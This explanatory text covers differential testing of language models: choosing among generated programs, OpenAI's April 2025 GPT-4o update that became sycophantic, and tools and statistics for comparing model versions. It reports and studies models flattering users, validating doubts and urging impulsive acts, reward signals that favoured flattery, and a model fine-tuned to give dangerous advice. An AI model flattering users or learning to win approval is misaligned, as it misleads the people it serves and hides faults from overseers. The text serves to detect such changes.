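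Having the second model answer the question too and comparing the two answers is ordinary differential testing. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that this works better than measuring how surprising the second model finds the first model's answer, though it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. Both methods fail when the models share a misconception, because the second model then finds the wrong answer unsurprising or gives it too.

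### Running generated programs against one another

Unlike most of what language models write, programs can be run, so a tester can compare their outputs exactly even if the programs have no line in common.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use this to choose among several programs that a model writes for the same request. Their tool, DiffCodeGen, works when there are no tests, as is usual for new code:

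1. It gets several candidate programs from the model, for example by sampling repeatedly or by sending 18 slightly reworded versions of the request.
2. It picks one candidate and runs a *coverage-guided fuzzer* on it. The fuzzer makes many random changes to inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program.
3. It runs all the candidates on these inputs and records what they do.
4. It sorts the candidates into two groups by behaviour and returns the most central program of the larger group.

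Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes five versions. For [1, 2, 3], all five return 2. For [1, 2, 3, 4], three return 2.5, and the other two return 3 because they take the upper of the two middle numbers. DiffCodeGen would return one of the three versions that gave 2.5, without anyone having to write a test or know the median.

He and colleagues tested the tool with four language models and report that it improved each model's results. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it took about a fifth as long as earlier selection methods for models running locally and about 5% as long for models accessed through a company's service. It used about 4% as many input tokens, because the earlier methods use a language model to write test inputs or help choose the answer.

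The vote is weaker than the one among compilers, since all the candidates usually come from the same model. If most of them misinterpret the request in the same way, the larger group will be wrong. The request may also be unclear. Some definitions of the median of an even-length list take the upper middle number, so a user who wanted that would get the wrong program from a majority that followed the usual definition. Inputs that the request does not cover, such as an empty list, cause the same problem as undefined behaviour in C.

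The fuzzer also explores only one candidate program. If another candidate has a special case that the first lacks, such as one for lists of more than 1,000 numbers, nothing leads the fuzzer to try a list that long. Running it on several candidates would find more of these differences. This would take more computer time, but the model would not have to generate more text.

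## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: version comparisons that missed a change

A computer can run a program or mark a multiple-choice answer, but it has no comparable way to check most of a chatbot's conversation. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company compared the new version with the old one in several ways and released it, but began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

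Most of the details come from two OpenAI posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, is a short statement, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a much fuller account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

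### What OpenAI changed in training

For each update, OpenAI starts from a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

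The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

As a made-up example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training will favour flattery.

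### What each comparison showed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company picked the few that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations, then tried these on some users in an *A/B test*, which gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. One candidate, called HH internally, stood out.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the new version |
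|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they used ChatGPT | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Their impressions after long use | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the checks for deployment tracked sycophancy specifically.

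The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times journalists report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording a formal objection.

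OpenAI says it had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions alone were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

### How users noticed

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained about constant, exaggerated praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

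By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had this fault, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also describe nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises.

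### Noticing a difference and judging it a fault

OpenAI explains that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough, its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and it should have paid more attention to its testers. The episode is a clear example of a failed differential test between two versions of GPT-4o, though OpenAI does not describe it that way.

When two C compilers disagree on a valid Csmith program, at least one of them is wrong, so noticing the difference is almost the same as finding a fault. GPT-4o's testers also noticed a difference, but OpenAI had designed the update to change the model's personality, so a difference in tone was not evidence of a fault.

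The versions shared a specification, the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI describes no criterion for how much agreement was too much, or for distinguishing a warmer tone from flattery. A tester who felt that something was off could not point to a rule that the new version broke.

The A/B test counted an answer as better if users liked it more. This criterion favored flattery, because people tend to like it. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports on a Stanford study from March 2026 in which 11 language models sided with the user in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they themselves were right.

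A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the old version's answers and 70% of the more flattering new version's. With 100 ratings for each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the new version's lead could be chance. With 10,000 ratings each, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be chance.

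The A/B test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of ratings to judge it in the test. A model that had learned to win approval without giving better answers would do well in both.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed the faults in serving Claude. A stray Thai word in an English answer is clearly an error, but the overall effect was small and hard to detect. Many of GPT-4o's users may have still liked the new version while the most vocal ones complained, so the public reaction doesn't contradict the A/B test. OpenAI still had to decide whether an answer that users prefer can be a fault.

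### Measuring the property that changed

A direct test would have run both versions on the same prompts designed to invite flattery, such as bad business plans or false claims stated with confidence, and counted how often each version agreed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022 and that OpenAI's own was still in progress. Such a test detects only the property it was designed to measure. The alternative is to compare the two versions' answers without choosing a property in advance, which tools that describe differences between sets of text try to do.

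Even a good test of sycophancy that compared HH with the March version would have revealed only the increase, because the March version was already sycophantic. Small changes can also add up if each update is compared only with the one before. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. If OpenAI had rejected any update that raised the share of sycophantic answers by more than 3 percentage points, five updates of 2 points each would all have passed, raising the share by 10 points in total. Also comparing every version with one fixed reference would catch the total increase.

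The cause was also hard to find because the update included several changes, which may have produced the problem only in combination. Delta debugging can find such combinations, but each check would have required another round of training and a reliable measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI did not yet have. That may be why the company offered only an "early assessment" of the cause.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers, because OpenAI did not report in its posts how often they had found earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they did so for most updates, their impression of this one carried little information, and a company that stopped every release on such grounds would release very little. OpenAI could have kept a record of past objections and their outcomes, which would have given it some basis for weighing this one.

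### What OpenAI did afterwards

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

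OpenAI published the evaluations that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report on its next main model. On a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, where a lower score means less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The baseline was the GPT-4o of that summer, so these figures don't show how the withdrawn April version would have scored.

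OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive* objects that penalizing the visible forms of a fault may teach a model subtler ones that users don't notice, though it accepts that the short-term improvement is large. A good score on a measure is weaker evidence once the measure becomes a training target, as the thumbs-up ratings did in April. A test that played no part in the training would be more convincing.

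About a week after GPT-5's release, OpenAI made the model "warmer and friendlier" and said that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous version, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports. The April update had lacked this comparison. However, the result depended on how OpenAI distinguished sycophancy from praise such as "Good question", which the new update added, and Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company had not explained the difference.

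That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 with an update from 3 October. On two new tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations about emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both tests on the August version only after releasing it.

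The improvement is this large partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed the old version a low score. The same addendum reports a slight decline on a set of factual questions, from 46% correct to 44%.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

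Outside researchers have since found fewer failures in newer models, but still some. *FIGS (2026)*, a benchmark for sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, rates each answer from 1 to 4 and counts 2 or more as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 210 of 390 tests, 50 of them severely, and the newer GPT-6 Astra failed 107, 12 of them severely. With a different prompt, which the benchmark calls "factual", Sol failed 28 and Astra failed 12. Comparisons between versions therefore have to use the same prompt, or the effect of a change in the instructions could be mistaken for a change in the model.

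It is harder to check whether a tester's objection can now stop a release, because an update that OpenAI never launches may leave no public trace. On 29 October 2026 the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. This time it announced the change and published a comparison with the 7 October version. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on MentalHealthBench, a test of conversations about mental health, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's score had a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and a drop of 3 is probably more than noise. But the specialist site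 Mixed noted that OpenAI's release note included no comparative results for flattery, which the update was meant to reduce.

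## Comparing versions on open-ended text

OpenAI's testers sensed that the April version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but they had no way to measure how its answers had changed. Comparing the answers word for word would not have helped, because almost every pair of long answers differs. If two versions of a model choose the same next token 99% of the time, the chance that they write the same 300-token answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% agreement, the chance is about one in five million.

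A useful comparator has to ignore this rewording and still detect a change such as more flattery. *Spotlight*, the tool presented in *What's the Difference?* (2025), looks for patterns of words that appear more often in one set of answers than chance would explain, and leaves people to interpret the patterns. Most other tools use a language model to describe the differences, then test whether the descriptions are true.

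### Describing differences in words

Zhong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022. They had a language model read two sets of texts and propose statements such as "set A contains more X", then tested how well each statement told the sets apart. Dunlap (2024), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the idea to pictures. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, then adapted it to pairs of answers that two models give to the same prompts. They look for "vibes", which are scales such as formal to friendly:

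1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales on which the answers differ.
2. Two cheaper models act as judges on further pairs. A pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are similar or the scale doesn't apply.
3. VibeCheck drops scales on which the judges agree poorly or the models hardly differ.
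4. It gives GPT-4o the pairs that the remaining scales assign to the wrong model, and asks for new scales. By default it does three rounds.

The measure of how far two models differ on a scale is the average score over N pairs:

S = (1/N) Σ score

If A's answer is friendlier in 40 of 100 pairs, B's is friendlier in 15, and the two are similar in the rest, S is (40 − 15)/100 = 0.25. VibeCheck drops scales with S below 0.05.

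Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Llama used more humour and formatting than the other two and commented less on ethics. A simple classifier using scores on traits like these identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% using ten standard scales that GPT-4o had listed as a baseline.

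VibeCheck's scales predicted which answer users preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did no better than the standard scales. The tool doesn't discard scales that fail to predict preferences. Dunlap and colleagues assume that GPT-4o's instructions make it propose scales that matter to users. Predictions were more accurate for mathematics solutions (73%) and image captions (89%), but language models had supplied those preferences, so these results are weak evidence of how well the scales predict people's preferences.

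As another check, the VibeCheck paper compared the tool's findings with those of 200 people who had studied answers by humans and by GPT-3.5. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and sticks to the literal question.

### Testing a description on new prompts

A language model asked how two sets of text differ will usually name a difference, whether or not it is real. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested five methods that use language models to find patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. They tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, was between 0.4 and 0.95. They studied one model at a time, but a search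 for differences between two versions can also report differences that aren't real.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after a change. They group prompts by topic and have a language model describe how the two versions differ in each group, based on about 20 pairs of answers. A second model then sees the description and a new answer, without knowing which version wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each version. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the versions.

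With many descriptions, some will pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this strong if the versions didn't differ. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / m

where q is the false discovery rate the tester will accept. It keeps the first k descriptions. With 20 descriptions and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03 and the rest are larger than 0.05, it keeps three.

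To see whether the method finds known differences, the researchers gave one copy of a model an instruction to adopt a personality trait. They did this for 36 traits, four times each, and every run produced at least one description that matched the trait. They then tested three real changes. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 descriptions) | Passages to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
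|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited facts included the capital of Albania, and the edited model kept drifting to Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. A standard test comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change. The model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter showed no difference on the first set of prompts but gave incomplete or wrong answers more often on the second. The results of these comparisons therefore depend heavily on the prompts.

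A description that passes may still be inaccurate in some details. For example, it may combine several differences when only one of them distinguishes the versions.

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) tests descriptions more strictly, by whether they let a reader predict what a model will do. It compares small classifiers trained on tabular data, not language models. One language model gets inputs with both classifiers' outputs and describes where the two differ. A second language model gets this description, new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and predicts the other classifier's outputs.

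For pairs of simple classifiers that disagreed on 20–25% of inputs about blood donation, the predictions were right on 64% of the inputs where the pair disagreed and 83% of those where it agreed. That is about 79% overall, hardly better than the 75–80% from always copying the first classifier's output, but copying gets every disagreement wrong. With two possible answers, randomly flipping the first classifier's output would give two scores that add up to about 100%. These add up to 147%, so the descriptions do contain information. For decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, showing the model the rules raised the best scores to 75% on disagreements and 94% on agreements.

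### Comparing probabilities on fixed text

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, avoid random answers by running both models on the same existing text. They recorded the probability each model gave to each word in about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. They then looked for groups of similar words in similar contexts that one model predicted better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were".

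To find the groups, Tjuatja and Neubig represent each word as 768 numbers that describe its meaning and context, plus the two models' probabilities for it. They scale up the probabilities to make up 70% of the list's total magnitude, because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each list from about 50 of 3,000 reusable patterns. For each pattern, they group up to 50 words that match it best. They keep the group if the typical gap between the models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than e (about 2.7) times the other. A language model labels the groups, and they correct or discard bad labels.

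Researchers compared two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The larger models were better at unusual styles such as archaic spelling. The 7-billion-parameter models from the two families predicted the text almost equally well overall, with perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80 (lower is better). But comparisons between families revealed more groups of differences than any other comparison, so an average can hide many differences that cancel out.

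A model that predicts a word better than another model does will not necessarily write it more often. Tjuatja and Neubig checked this with 500 texts that each of two models wrote freely. Six of the eight words or symbols expected to be more common in one model's texts were more common. The method also requires access to the models' word probabilities.

### Grouping and ranking differences

When a language model lists the differences between the answers in each of 1,000 pairs, it can produce thousands of remarks, many of them about the same change. A reviewer needs a short list, as a compiler developer does after a night of fuzzing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) groups such remarks by meaning. Software first replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group. It then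 converts each remark to a list of numbers that is similar for remarks with similar meanings, and groups remarks whose lists are similar. A language model summarizes each group in one sentence. The software drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the remarks attribute the difference to the same model.

A judge checks each sentence on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues report its *frequency* f, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its *accuracy* a, the share of those on which the expected model shows it more strongly. Earlier work ranked differences by a single number that is equivalent to

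D = f · (2a − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the expected model, has D = 0.1. So does one that appears on every prompt but points to the expected model only 55% of the time.

Ranking by D can place the most serious change below less serious ones. Kempf and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. This difference had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, giving a D of 0.73. The copy also gave dangerous or unethical advice. This finding had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts, giving a D of 0.034.

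They therefore also had three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting each difference would be to a developer. The dangerous advice averaged 2.67 and the shorter answers 1.67. The order is right, but 2.67 is a low score for dangerous advice, so a person should still read the whole list.

The method also works on real updates. It found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, a change Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this with a simple text search, which found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

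A rival method based on a sparse autoencoder did about as well, but it described the same change as more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw tables. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal features in a similar way and recommends the approach only as a first step before more rigorous tests.

Pope and colleagues group descriptions by their effect on the judge's scores rather than by their wording. If two descriptions lead the judge to give similar scores to the same answers, they probably describe the same change, even if they share no words.

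### Language models as judges

Most of these tools use a language model judge as the comparator. One way to measure its consistency is to see how often two judges agree, after allowing for luck. *Cohen's kappa* does this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If two judges agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

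In VibeCheck's comparison of Llama with GPT-4 and Claude, agreement between the judges (κ) ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 over the top ten scales. It was lowest for the use of personal pronouns, which a program could count exactly. For mathematics solutions, the judges agreed well on whether an answer labelled its steps (0.90) but poorly on how much mathematical notation it used (0.33). Judges are therefore a poor choice for measuring anything that ordinary software can measure.

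Judges may also favour an answer because it comes first or second. VibeCheck asks each judge about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and scores the pair 0 if the verdict changes. Kempf and colleagues ask once and choose the order at random. This takes half as many judge calls but only spreads the bias evenly over the two models, so the bias still adds noise.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help if a judge favours its own style, because it will do so in either order. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and one of their judges, Llama 3, was also one of the models they compared. Asking which answer is friendlier, rather than which is better, probably leaves less room for favouritism. Pope and colleagues hide which version wrote each answer, but a judge may still recognize the style.

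Length can also bias a judge, in a direction that is hard to predict. In VibeCheck's mathematics test, where both models had the right answer, the judges preferred GPT-4o's solutions to Llama's 76% of the time, and explaining too much counted against an answer. In other settings, a judge might mistake length for thoroughness. Testers can count tokens separately, as Kempf and colleagues did, and compare only answers of similar length.

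The best evidence for judges comes from comparing them with something more reliable. In the Gemini test, the judge found the difference in table use on 11.4% of new prompts, close to the 13-point increase measured by the text search. Pope and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a description matched the trait they had planted, and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Matching a description to a known trait is easier than recognizing the trait in an answer.

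### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the old version flatters the user in 10% of its answers and the new version does so in 15%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of answers needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two rates. Here this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680. A tester who checks 20 behaviours could guard against chance findings by dividing the 5% level by 20, which replaces 1.96 with 3.02:

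| Old rate | New rate | Answers per version, one behaviour | Answers per version, 20 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 | 110 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 44,700 |

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge detects only 80% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will flag 17% of the old version's answers and 20.5% of the new one's. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, and the tester needs about 1,950 answers instead of 680. The figures also assume that each answer comes from a different prompt. Running ten prompts 68 times each mostly shows how the versions behave on those ten.

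Many prompts give a behaviour no chance to appear. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither of their two methods detected the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts were suited to revealing it, and even on those it rarely showed. If only 5% of prompts invite flattery, and two versions flatter on 10% and 15% of those, their overall rates are 0.5% and 0.75%, and the tester needs about 15,600 answers per version to detect the difference. Testers who already suspect flattery can avoid needing so many answers by choosing prompts that invite it.

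Controlling false discoveries also has a cost. When Madras and colleagues added a statistical filter to the five methods, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% they had aimed for, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns with the same number of queries. Their own tool, *DISCO*, recovers some of this loss by testing each suspected pattern in rounds and dropping unpromising ones early. Each round's p-value becomes a factor

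e = κ · p^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Cohen's kappa), and the tool multiplies the factors together. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5 and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. Three strong rounds give 125, whereas for a pattern that isn't real the product is at most 1 on average. DISCO found more real patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

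### Why a prompt is a weaker bug report than a program

A developer can usually run a reduced C program once to confirm a miscompilation and once more to check the fix.

A prompt that produced a flattering answer gives much less information. If the old version gives a flattering answer to this prompt 10% of the time and the new one 15%, a developer who tries the new version once has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Seeing a flattering answer is also weak evidence of a regression, because the old version would have produced one nearly as often. After a fix, the developer would need 19 clean answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 15%, and those answers would not show that the rate is back to 10%.

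Testing a single prompt can also be misleading. Madras and colleagues distinguish a *failure case*, one bad answer, from a *failure mode*, a pattern that predicts which inputs will produce bad answers. Developers could fix the answer to one prompt without changing the pattern.

A more useful report would include the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, each version's failure rate, and the exact model and settings. If a judge counted the failures, the report should also include the judge's instructions, because a different judge may give different rates.

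### The five conditions on open-ended text

When a new version is meant to behave differently, the two versions no longer share a specification, but written rules can partly replace it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "production contracts", written requirements that a company checks before it adopts a new model. In a small manual trial with Claude models, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python, and other Claude models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Such rules work well for format because anyone can see when an answer breaks them. A rule against flattery, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, is much harder to apply.

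Repeated sampling compensates for the lack of determinism, since a rate over many answers is far more stable than one answer. In Pope and colleagues' three repeated runs, differences between runs accounted for only 0.02% of the variation in results. But the model must stay the same during sampling, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that an unchanged model name doesn't guarantee this. In the trial with Claude models, Sonnet 4's database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service, but with only one answer per day, they couldn't distinguish that from ordinary sampling variation.

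An open-ended prompt has no single correct result, but testers can check properties that any good answer must have, and each check has a definite result. For example, a summary should not contain a figure that is missing from the article, and code should run. In the Claude trial, these checks revealed regressions on tasks that required structured data, while database and login functions were mostly stable. An answer can pass every such check and still be bad. For example, a flattering reply to a poor business plan may be the right length, well formatted and free of false statements.

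The *comparator* will sometimes be wrong, so testers need to know how often. Running the whole comparison on two copies of the same version measures the rate of false alarms, and planting a known change shows what the comparison can detect. Pope and colleagues recovered all 36 of their planted traits, but those came from explicit instructions and were probably easier to spot than a side effect of training. Kempf and colleagues planted two changes by training and missed one. They recommend that people verify any important finding, which can rule out false alarms but can't reveal changes the tool never reported.

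*Correlated errors* are the hardest problem to fix, because two versions of a model share many faults and the judge may share them too. GPT-4o missed GPT-3.5's invented facts, which the human readers had spotted. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of their GPT-based method. Using judges from several companies should help but won't remove the problem.

Human answers, like those in the Stanford study of personal dilemmas, are a more independent reference. They can reveal faults that both versions share.
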